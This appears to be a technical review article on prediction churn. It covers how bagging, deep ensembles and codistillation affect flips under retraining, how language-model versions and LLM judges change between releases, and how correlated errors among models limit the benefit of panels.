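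| Dataset (training examples) | One network | Deep ensemble, 5 | Bagging, 2 | Bagging, 5 | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI (304) | 16.8 | 16.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| CYP2D6 (427) | 13.3 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Pgp (780) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| BACE (968) | 15.6 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| TADF (1,007) | 13.4 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| MOF-thermal (1,251) | 21.8 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 7.4 |
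| BBB-Martins (1,300) | 8.3 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| BBBP (1,305) | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| AMES (4,658) | 15.7 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

Deep ensembles reduced churn by 5% or less on every dataset except MOF-thermal, a dataset on how well porous crystals withstand heat. Dropout averaging and weight averaging did not reduce churn any more consistently. On the split in the paper's main table, the effects of the three methods ranged from 22.3% fewer flips to 12.5% more. Five-member bagging cut flips by 40–54% on that split, and by 43–52% when averaged over all three splits, without lowering accuracy. Prastalo and Jablonka conclude that an ensemble's members have to be trained on different data to reduce this kind of churn.

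Label flips understate how much retraining affects a laboratory that tests only the highest-scoring molecules. On AMES, the dataset about DNA damage, two single networks shared fewer than one of their top ten molecules on average. Bagging raised this to between one and two. Two different lists can both be good, though. About 89% of the single networks' top ten had the property in question, compared with 51% of all the test molecules.

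### Why bagging had an easier test

The comparison between deep ensembles and bagging is less fair than it looks. Prastalo and Jablonka keep one pool of training records fixed throughout. To retrain a deep ensemble, they draw a new bootstrap from the pool and train all five members on it. To retrain a bagged ensemble, they draw five new bootstraps, each from the whole pool.

Two versions of the bagged ensemble are therefore two averages of random draws from the same pool. As the number of members grows, both averages approach the same limit, so churn approaches zero no matter how sensitive a single network is to its data. The correlation *r* between the members' changes is zero by design. In the deep ensemble, all members share the new bootstrap, so adding members cannot average out its effect.

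On three regression datasets, with numerical outcomes such as how well a compound dissolves in water, bagging reduced the average difference between versions by 29–32% with two members and 55–58% with five. These reductions are close to the 29% and 55% predicted by the rule for independent members. Symmetric KL divergence should behave like a squared change when changes are small, so it should fall by 50% with two members and 80% with five. On the nine classification datasets, it fell by 54–67% and 83–89%.

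This test can make bagging appear to reduce churn when it would increase churn with new data. As an extreme example, suppose the lender gives every applicant the average default rate in its records, and let *v* be the variance of that rate from one sample of borrowers to another. Under the protocol, a "single model" is the average of one bootstrap from a fixed pool, and its variance is also about *v*. The average of five bootstraps has variance *v*/5, so bagging appears to reduce churn by 55%. If each retraining used a new sample of borrowers, the plain average would have variance *v*, while the bagged average would have variance *v* from the new sample plus *v*/5 from its own resampling. Bagging would then increase churn by about 10%.

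A neural network's predictions change less smoothly with its data than an average does, so bagging probably does make them steadier on new samples, but the study can't show by how much. A fair test would draw a new sample for each version and let bagging resample only within that sample. The appendices cover other kinds of network, different amounts of data and the three splits, but not this test. Until someone runs it, the 40–54% is best read as how much averaging reduces the noise that resampling creates.

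The deep ensembles' results carry over to new data more directly, because all their members faced the same change in training data. These results suggest that the small networks' predictions changed mainly because of the data and only slightly because of the seeds. Averaging five members removes four-fifths of the variance due to seeds. If that lowers churn by 5%, and so variance by about 10%, seeds caused about an eighth of the total variance. The same calculation for MOF-thermal gives a little under half. Seeds seem to matter much more in large image classifiers, so the results for those models don't contradict these.

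Bagging could add churn when the data barely changes. If the lender retrained on the same records, a single network would differ only in its seed, while five bagged networks would also differ in their resamples. With seeds causing an eighth of the variance, the single network would have 0.125 units of variance and the bagged ensemble 0.2, so the ensemble would flip about a quarter more predictions. The lender could prevent this by keeping each record assigned to the same ensemble members every month.

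### Penalising disagreement during training

Prastalo and Jablonka's own method, twin-bootstrap, combines bagging with codistillation. Two networks train together on separate bootstraps. At each step, both networks make predictions for both batches of examples. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_A+\mathcal{L}_B+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where the first two terms are each network's ordinary loss on its own batch, and the third is the symmetric KL divergence between their predictions. The final prediction is the average of the two. With *λ* = 0, this is two-member bagging. They chose the largest *λ* that kept accuracy on the development dataset within two percentage points of a single network's, which was 300, and used it on the other eight.

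Twin-bootstrap cut churn by a median of 65%, using about twice the computation of one network. It flipped fewer predictions than two-member bagging on seven of the eight other datasets, and its overall rank was statistically indistinguishable from that of five-member bagging. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, but most of that came from a 7.1-point drop on MOF-thermal. The setting also doesn't transfer to other kinds of network. An image classifier pretrained on a large dataset lost about 26 points of accuracy with *λ* = 300, but with *λ* = 10 it kept its accuracy and its churn fell from 11.1% to 5.0%.

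Twin-bootstrap draws both its samples from the whole pool, so it has the same advantage as bagging. A variant in one of the appendices lacks this advantage because it trains both networks on one bootstrap, which changes from version to version, just as in the deep ensemble's test. This variant still reduced churn on 10 of 11 datasets, by 5.3 percentage points on average. On the development dataset, it removed 7.1 points of the 16.1% churn, while the deep ensemble removed 0.3 points. These results are the best evidence in the study that a method can reduce churn when all members receive the same new data.

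Averaging doesn't change how each member reacts to new data, whereas a penalty during training can weaken that reaction and may also make the networks less confident. Twin-bootstrap lowered symmetric KL divergence by 98–99% but reduced flips much less, possibly because the scores moved closer to the threshold, where even small changes can flip a label. A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates would need to check that they were still accurate and that the networks still changed their predictions when new data warranted it. Experiments on resamples of one pool can't test the latter.

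### A guarantee for bagging

Mathematics gives bagging some support that doesn't depend on these experiments. In *Bagging Provides Assumption-Free Stability* (2024), Soloff, Barber and Willett prove that bagging limits the influence of single records for any learning method with bounded outputs, whatever the data. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the lender has *n* records, and *p* is the chance that a resample includes a given record. With unlimited resamples, and leaving out a term that is negligible for large *n*, the share of records whose removal would change an applicant's score by more than *ε* is at most

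$$\frac{1}{4n\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The proof uses the resamples that leave a record out. Their average score is what bagging would give if the record were removed from the data, so a record has a large influence only if members that include it give quite different scores from members that don't. Many records can't all have this effect, because together they would have to account for more variance than the members' scores contain. The variance of scores between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4.

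For ordinary bootstraps, the probability *p* that a member is trained on a given record is about 0.63, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is about 1.72. If the lender has 10,000 records, at most 1.7% of them could each change a given applicant's score by more than 0.05. A deep ensemble has no such guarantee because every member is trained on every record, which makes *p* = 1 and the bound infinite.

The theorem limits the effect of removing one record, while a monthly update replaces hundreds. The effects of those replacements could add up, particularly if the new borrowers all differ from the old ones in the same way. The theorem also limits changes in scores rather than decisions. Because it gives a worst-case limit for any method, it doesn't show that bagging will improve a method that is already stable, such as predicting the average default rate.

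### Finding the predictions likely to flip

A lender that can't afford to run an ensemble could train one extra model and use it only to find decisions that might flip with retraining. Prastalo and Jablonka call this churn-ranked triage. They rank test examples by how much retrained networks disagree about them and send the highest-ranked ones to a human reviewer.

With one extra retraining, reviewing the top 30% of examples caught 48–83% of all flips, depending on the dataset, whereas a random choice would catch 30%. The paper's summary and a figure caption give 58–100% for one extra retraining, but an appendix shows that this range requires all ten retrained networks. The 58–100% range is also an upper bound, not a forecast, because the same ten networks are used both to rank the examples and to define which ones flip.

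Applicants with scores close to 0.5 are the most likely to flip, so the lender can use the score itself to identify likely flips without training an extra model. Prastalo and Jablonka tested this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a two-class prediction is at 0.5. The top tenth of examples by entropy contained 21–47% of flips, compared with 25–60% for the top tenth by disagreement. The extra model improved the result by between about one and 13 percentage points, so on some datasets it would hardly be worth training. Neither ranking is designed to find applicants whom every version of the model misjudges in the same way.

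## How much do language models change from one version to the next?

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to decide whether borrowers' letters describe real hardship. The lender did not train this model. It sends each letter to an AI company's servers and receives only a decision, so it can't tell why a decision changes. If the same letter gets a yes in June and a no in July, the model may have picked different words at random, or the company may have changed how it runs the model or switched to a new version.

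### Decoding, serving and new versions

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness in decoding, but some variation remains. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the probabilities the model computes for each token. Successive requests may also go to different processors. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) therefore treat these probabilities as noisy measurements and look for shifts in their average.

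Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token of output each time. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of these changes, though one provider they contacted said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a single step of further training, so some of the changes may have altered hardly any answers. It also can't distinguish new parameters from new hardware or software.

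Serving faults can have obvious effects even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

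If the fault had struck 16% of requests independently, the lender could nearly always have avoided its effects by asking for ten answers to each letter and taking a majority vote. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, and most of the ten answers might have been faulty. Taking the vote across models from different companies would have offered better protection, since the fault affected only one company's models.

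The best-known early study of changes between versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. According to Cacioli, they found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared openly different versions, so it is not evidence of hidden changes.

### The Reliable Change Index

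Measuring the effect of a new version requires separating it from the effect of random decoding. Cacioli did this with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's measurement error. In place of patients, Cacioli used 2,000 exam questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, each with ten possible answers. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All of them ran on a single computer, which rules out changes by an outside provider.

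The calculation starts with *p*, the share of a version's ten answers to a question that are correct. To estimate how repeatable these shares are, Cacioli split the ten answers into two random halves and correlated the halves' scores across all questions. Five answers are less reliable than ten, so a standard correction raises this correlation *c* to 2*c*/(1 + *c*). The result is the reliability, *R*, which was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1. Each version's standard error of measurement is then

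$$\text{SEM}=\text{SD}(p)\sqrt{1-R},$$

where SD(*p*) is the standard deviation of the shares across questions. For the two Llama versions, the standard errors are 0.058 and 0.062. The index divides the change in a question's share by the combined error:

$$\text{RCI}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2+\text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}}.$$

The denominator for Llama is 0.085. If the number of correct answers to a question rises from five to eight out of ten, the index is 0.3/0.085, or 3.5. If it rises from five to six, the index is 1.2. Cacioli counts a change as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which measurement error alone should cause only 5% of the time.

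| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| All reliable changes | 21.3% | 28.0% |

In both pairs, many changes in opposite directions produced a small net gain in accuracy. Llama 3.1 became less accurate in physics and Qwen 3 in law, but each improved in the other three subjects.

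The Llama figure of 21.3% depends on the cutoff for a reliable change. Elsewhere in the paper, the counts of improved and deteriorated questions add up to 591, or 29.6% of the total, probably because Cacioli calculated the error twice. The printed standard errors seem to cover only the questions left after some exclusions, and they put the cutoff at two answers in ten. Across all 2,000 questions, the same formula gives a slightly larger error, which raises the cutoff to three answers in ten. Both cutoffs give the same count for Qwen.

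The excluded questions, which both versions always got right or always got wrong, made up 52.4% of the total for Llama and 67.4% for Qwen. Among the remaining Qwen questions, 85.9% changed reliably, but this share is high partly because the exclusions removed most of the stable questions. The shares of all 2,000 questions better indicate how much change a user would notice, though they don't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

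### How much of this is noise?

The index uses the same error value for every question, although decoding noise varies greatly between questions. The noise is zero for a question that a model always gets right and largest for one that it gets right half the time. If a model's true accuracy on a question stays at 50%, two sets of ten answers will still differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, and by at least three about a quarter of the time. So some of the "reliable" changes on questions of medium difficulty are probably noise.

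Cacioli used a permutation test to compare the counts with those from 1,000 random reshufflings of the version labels. For Qwen, 306 questions improved, slightly more than the 95th percentile of the reshuffled counts (299). The 254 that deteriorated did not exceed this limit, and Cacioli concludes that chance could have produced that number.

But the test doesn't seem to measure decoding noise. Cacioli's limit for Qwen matches what coin tosses would produce. If someone tossed a coin for each of the 560 changed questions, more than 299 would come up heads about 5% of the time. This suggests that each reshuffling swapped the old and new scores of randomly chosen questions, which would randomise the direction of the changes but leave their number at 560. Improvements and deteriorations could then never both pass, because each would have to exceed half the total. Both did pass for Llama (321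 and 270, against a limit of 229), but the limit fits the lower count of 426 changed questions, while the observed numbers come from the higher count of 591.

Comparing two sets of ten answers from the same version would test for noise more directly, but most of the changes are probably too large to be noise. Among the reliably changed questions, the median change was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine out of ten for Qwen.

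### Ten answers from one model

Asking one model the same question ten times and averaging the answers creates an ensemble whose members all have the same parameters. Random decoding affects each answer separately, while a change of model version affects all ten. Averaging therefore reduces decoding noise but doesn't reduce the change between versions.

The table shows the chance of a negative flip when the lender takes a majority vote over different numbers of answers from each version. The question is yes-or-no, and the old version answers it correctly 60% of the time.

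| Answers per version | New version also right 60% of the time | New version right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 36% |
| 11 | 19% | 57% |
| 101 | 2% | 96% |

Sampling more answers makes a negative flip less likely when the old and new versions are equally good at a question, but almost certain when the new version is worse, because random decoding no longer masks the difference.

Cacioli's figures allow a rough estimate of how much averaging sampled answers helps. When two answers by the same version to the same question were scored as right or wrong, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 for Llama 3, 0.74 for Llama 3.1, 0.89 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.96 for Qwen 3. These correlations and the accuracies give the variance that decoding adds to a change in a question's score, and the size of the reliable changes gives a minimum for the variance that the new version adds. The shared proportion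 of the variance, *r* in the formula for an averaged change, is therefore at least 0.33 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen. Averaging ten answers would then shrink the typical (root-mean-square) change by at most 37% for Llama and 9% for Qwen. If all the change came from decoding, the reduction would be 68%.

Repeated sampling is still useful for measuring a version change. Comparing a single answer from each version of Llama at temperature zero missed 42% of the changes that the index counted as reliable. A model's rate of correct answers to a question can fall from 90% to 60% without changing its most probable answer. Cacioli estimates that three samples per question would be enough for a reliability of 0.90.

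Repeated sampling has the same limit in essay scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between repeated marks accounted for only 7.8% of the total variance, so the models were fairly consistent. Yet all five version updates in the study shifted the average mark, by 19 to 133 points. All the models ran on Amazon's servers, and the shifts could have come from new parameters, changes in serving, or both.

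### Language models as judges

Companies and researchers often use a language model as a judge, to grade other models' answers, search results or research proposals. A change in the judge can look like a change in what it grades, and can be hard to detect from the judge's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax models, but that result doesn't show how many individual judgements changed.

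Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, looked at individual judgements. They asked successive models from four families to grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones from two public collections. They kept the instructions the same and set the temperature to zero. They call a negative flip a regression, and count a grade as right only if it matches the human one exactly.

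The table gives their results for a simple prompt called UMBRELA. The last two columns come from the paper's accuracy figures, averaged over the two collections.

| Update | Negative flips, share of all judgements | Change in accuracy | Share of old correct judgements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | +7.0 points | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | +0.6 points | 5% |
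| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% | +5.2 points | 11% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | −20.9 points | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 22.6% | −13.0 points | 38% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6.7% | +15.0 points | 29% |

Parts of the paper describe the rates in the first column as shares of the old model's correct judgements, but the numbers fit only if they are shares of all judgements. In that case, positive flips minus negative flips should equal the gain in accuracy. Yu and colleagues report that going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would lose 21.8%, which is the positive flip rate for the update to Llama 3.1. Subtracting the 6.7% of negative flips leaves 15.1 points, almost exactly the gain in the table. The new models therefore lost a larger share of the old models' correct judgements than the paper's wording implies. GPT-5 Mini, for example, lost nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o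 Mini had got right.

Newer models were not always better judges, and the effect of an update depended on the prompt. Using EXAM, a longer procedure in which the model rates how well a passage answers a set of questions, reduced negative flips from 28.0% to 11.5% for the GPT update but increased them from 4.8% to 11.5% for the update from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash. Yu and colleagues suggest that a detailed procedure makes a judge more stable during a drastic update but gives a small update more steps at which to change the result.

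They also repeated the Gemini Flash judgements on one collection three times, and overall accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. Individual grades could still have changed in both directions without moving the average much, so some of the 2.3% in the smallest update may be noise.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this kind of noise directly. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals, then ran each version a second time. Rerunning the same version of Qwen replaced 24–29% of the proposals in the top 30%. Changing the version raised the share replaced above the same-version average by about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

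The updates also changed the models in different ways. Qwen became more lenient, while Gemma became more lenient towards strong proposals and stricter towards weak ones. The new Mistral still wrote a specific justification for each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, which made its scores useless for ranking. Averaging repeated scores from the new Mistral would hardly help, because random decoding, whose effects averaging removes, did not cause this problem.

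### Falling back on the old model

The lender could keep the old model running and send it only the letters that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to identify such cases. They tested five updates within model families, again with small open-weight models, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

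The simplest signal of a negative flip is the new model's confidence in its answer. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the new model was less confident in a randomly chosen negative flip than in a randomly chosen preserved correct answer 82–85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and in use nobody knows which those are. Across all questions, the figure dropped to 59–63%. Low confidence is a sign of errors in general, and the old model may have made many of the same ones.

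Comparing the two versions often helped predict flips in programming and harder mathematics. One signal, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. For one update on a programming benchmark, it ranked flips correctly 74% of the time among questions the old model got right, and 72% of the time among all questions. No signal worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

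Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but also undoes some positive ones. Suppose an update causes 5% negative flips and 10% positive flips. Repairing 30% of the negative flips adds 1.5 points of accuracy, but undoing 15% of the positive flips removes the same amount. As the ratio of positive to negative flips rises, the risk signal has to be more selective for the fallback to improve accuracy.

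Only one of the three examples that Sheng and Lu describe in detail had a clear net gain. The gain was 1.8 percentage points on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, or three problems. Judging by the percentages, the fallback repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and lost two correct answers. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal after seeing the results, and they present the method as a proof of concept.

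Some researchers train adapters to reduce negative flips. Fallback needs no retraining, but it requires access to the old model. Likelihood drift also requires the old model to process every request, even those it won't answer, and needs token probabilities that many companies don't provide. The old model may also become unavailable. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, a provider restricted access to one of the 12 models as a "legacy" version.

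### Would a panel of different models change less?

None of these studies measured whether a panel of different language models changes less than its members do when they all move to new versions. Yu and colleagues list ensembles of judges among the approaches they left unexplored, and no one seems to have published such a test elsewhere.

Sunkavalli's results hint that changes in different models can partly cancel out. Four of the essay-marking updates can form a panel in which each member changes version once. Their average marks changed by −133, −19, +125 and −71 points, an average size of 87. The panel's average mark would have fallen by only 24.5 points, because the one large increase offset much of the decreases. But this is a single combination of updates, and marks for individual essays could have moved much more than the average. Another hint is that Cacioli found a correlation of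 only 0.11 between the changes in Llama and those in Qwen.

A direct test could compare an old and a new version of a model from each of five families. Every version would answer the same 2,000 questions twenty times, in two batches of ten. Researchers would run open-weight models on their own computers so that no provider could change how the models were served. The difference between a version's two batches would measure decoding noise, and any additional difference between the old and new versions would come from the update.

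The researchers would then compare the panel's change with the average change of its members. If the members' changes were independent, the panel's typical change would be about 55% smaller. To show how much of the benefit comes from using different models, the researchers would also test fifty answers from a single model, which cost about as much as ten from each of five. Counting negative flips as well as churn would show whether a steadier panel also preserved correct answers. The test would need several rounds of releases, because the members might happen to change in similar or opposite ways in any one round.

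New versions rarely arrive on the same day. If the lender updates one of five members at a time, each update moves the panel's average by a fifth of that member's change. This makes the panel look steady from month to month, even if all five members eventually move in the same direction. The test should also compare the panel before the first update with the panel after the last.

Researchers could run a small version of this test without querying any model again. Zhang and Yang have released scores for 220 proposals, which the old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral each marked twice. Three model families is a small sample, and the new Mistral would hardly affect how the updated panel ranks the proposals because it gives almost all of them the same score.

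## Do shared data and objectives make ensemble members change together?

A panel of five language models from five companies may be less diverse than it looks, because the companies train on much of the same public text and tune their models towards similar goals. If these common influences also shape each new version, the five models could all change in the same direction, and averaging would hardly make the lender's decisions about hardship letters steadier. Researchers have hardly ever measured whether models change together, though they have often measured how frequently different models make the same mistakes.

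### How often models make the same mistakes

The nine judges in Kohli's panel came from seven model families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.391 across all 36 pairs. The formula for the effective number of members from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling, *M*/[1 + (*M* − 1)*r*], therefore gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

Judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same company, with average correlations of 0.39 and 0.44. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the instructions or raising the temperature hardly changed the average correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

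Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards to measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. On Stanford's HELM, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they had different makers and architectures.

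Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions.

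Numerical estimates also show the size and direction of shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a quantity of 100,000 has an error of −2. Each model answered each question about 350 times. After subtracting a model's average error on each question, they found almost no correlation between its repeated answers (−0.01 to 0.03). But differences in that average error between questions accounted for a median of 91% of the variance, so averaging thirty answers reduced a model's error by only 1.7%.

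Different models also shared much of this error. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.827, but a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure. Methods that limit the influence of those questions give 0.64 to 0.67. All the models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones, but this pattern explained only a small part of the shared error.

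### Shared training, hard questions or wrong answer keys?

Models might make the same mistake because they learned it from the same text or because the question is hard for any model. The answer key might also be wrong, in which case good models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong.

Errors in the answer key could make accurate models look more alike than weak ones. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and two models both give the truly correct answer to these. When both models are wrong on any other question, each picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the key marks both models wrong on 22% of all questions, they will give the same answer on 42% of those questions. If it marks both wrong on only 10%, they will agree on 53%, because errors in the key make up a larger share of the questions they both supposedly got wrong.

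Several checks suggest that wrong answer keys are not the main cause of shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' shared average errors by only about 5%. Kohli separately analysed 179 items whose key was fairly reliable because at least 80% of human annotators agreed on them. The effective number of judges rose, but only to 2.67. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open-weight models whether claims were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 on a set of simple facts with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.24 on the dataset with the least reliable labels. If wrong labels were the main cause, the second figure should have been higher.

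*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same question. For programming, Chen kept only the 63 problems for which the automatic grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models still failed the same five problems, and grader errors are unlikely to explain this.

Item difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause of shared errors. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar extent. If shared errors came only from items that people find ambiguous, the correlation would have remained after the shuffle, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Still, language models may not find the same items difficult as people do.

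Multiple-choice tests may also hide some gaps that all models share. Chen took 79 graduate-level science questions that at least one model had answered correctly in multiple-choice form, and asked them again without the options. This time there were ten that all 18 models got wrong. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the difference, since if 18 models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 99.4% of the time. Chen used a panel of language models to grade the free answers, and the graders could have shared errors of their own. But even when Chen accepted any answer that at least one grader had approved, there were three questions that every model got wrong.

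None of these researchers trained the same language models on separate bodies of text, so they can't say how much of the correlation comes from shared training. Difficulty and training are also not fully separate causes, since how difficult an example is for a language model depends partly on the text it was trained on.

### From shared errors to shared changes

We can infer little about churn from even a 0.8 correlation between models' errors, because errors that persist through retraining cancel when the lender subtracts an old score from a new one. The trend towards similar mistakes is also not enough to show that models change together. If two models score a letter 0.2 and 0.8, and their successors both score it 0.5, the models have become more alike by changing in opposite directions, and their average is still 0.5.

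The closest evidence on whether models change together is one correlation from Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Across the 431 questions that remained in the analysis for both families, the changes in the two families had a correlation of 0.11. With that many questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.20.

The next table uses this figure in the formula for an averaged change. The last two rows assume that models' changes are as strongly correlated as their errors, which nobody has shown.

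| Correlation of changes | Where the figure comes from | Reduction in typical change, five models | Reduction, unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent changes | 55% | 100% |
| 0.11 | Changes in Llama and Qwen | 46% | 67% |
| 0.39 | Errors of nine judges | 28% | 37% |
| 0.83 | Errors on Fermi problems | 7% | 9% |

If 0.11 is typical, a panel of five models would keep most of the benefit of independent changes. Across the confidence interval, the reduction would be between 40% and 54%. This estimate is inferred from one update in each of two small-model families, not measured on a panel.

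The inference also uses a correlation across questions in place of one across updates, because Cacioli observed many questions but only one update per family. A correlation across questions misses any shift common to all of them. If every new judge became more lenient by the same amount on every letter, the panel would become more lenient too, but the change would not show up in the correlation.

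The two families tended to be unsettled on the same questions. Of 2,000 questions, Cacioli's exclusions left 952 for Llama and 652 for Qwen. The two sets shared 431 questions, compared with about 310 expected by chance. But the benefit of averaging depends on whether the models change in the same direction, and on these questions their directions were almost unrelated.

Part of the 0.11 may come from the models' starting points rather than from the updates. A question that the old version nearly always got wrong had little room to get worse, and in both families such questions changed almost only for the better. If the old Llama and the old Qwen struggled with the same questions, both would tend to improve on them, which could produce some correlated change even if the two companies' updates had nothing in common.

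The formula also assumes that all members change by similar amounts. Qwen's average change per question was 0.67, more than twice Llama's 0.31. If we treat these figures as standard deviations, an average of the two models would change by about 0.38. That is much less than Qwen alone but more than Llama alone, so a lender already using Llama would have made its decisions less stable by adding Qwen.

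If the panel votes, correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict its churn. Chen gives an example about errors that works equally well for changes. Suppose three models agree on every yes-or-no question. After an update, each model flips half its answers, and any two models flip together on a quarter of the questions, as independent models would. This could happen in two ways:

- Exactly two models flip on 75% of the questions, and none flips on the rest. The majority vote changes on 75% of questions.
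- Exactly one model flips on 75% of the questions, and all three flip on the rest. The majority vote changes on 25% of questions.

Every pair of models behaves the same way in both cases. Chen found a similar gap in real errors. All 67 models failed the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The lender should therefore count how often several models flip on the same letter, as well as calculate their correlations.

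### What could change every member at once?

Members change together when an update replaces something they share, most clearly their training data. In Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry experiments, seeds caused only about an eighth of the variance when all members trained on the same new resample, which implies a correlation of about 0.88 between their changes. Llama and Qwen, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.11. The tasks and networks differ too much for this gap to measure the effect of sharing data, but it shows how widely *r* can vary.

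A common base model could have a similar effect. Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. If the lender fine-tunes five copies of one base model on its own letters, repeating only the fine-tuning with new seeds mostly produces changes specific to each member, but replacing the base model changes the starting point of all five.

Outsiders can't always tell whether two models share an ancestor. Kim and colleagues found two Meta models that gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which fits with one being built on a close relative of the other. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, but they knew of no public statement linking the two. Before relying on a panel, the lender could check for such pairs by comparing the models' wrong answers on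 old letters.

Distillation can also make models with different designs change together. Suppose five small student models learn to copy the same large teacher. When a new version replaces the teacher, the teacher's scores change with a standard deviation of 0.08, and each student's copying error changes independently with a standard deviation of 0.06. Each student's score then changes with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the correlation between students' changes is 0.64. Averaging all five lowers the standard deviation only to 0.084, because they all copy the teacher's change.

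The fourth possible link is the training objective. To make a language model more helpful, companies often collect human preferences between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If several language models learn from the same reward model, a flaw in its next version could push them all in the same direction. For example, new preference data that favours longer answers might make every model more long-winded.

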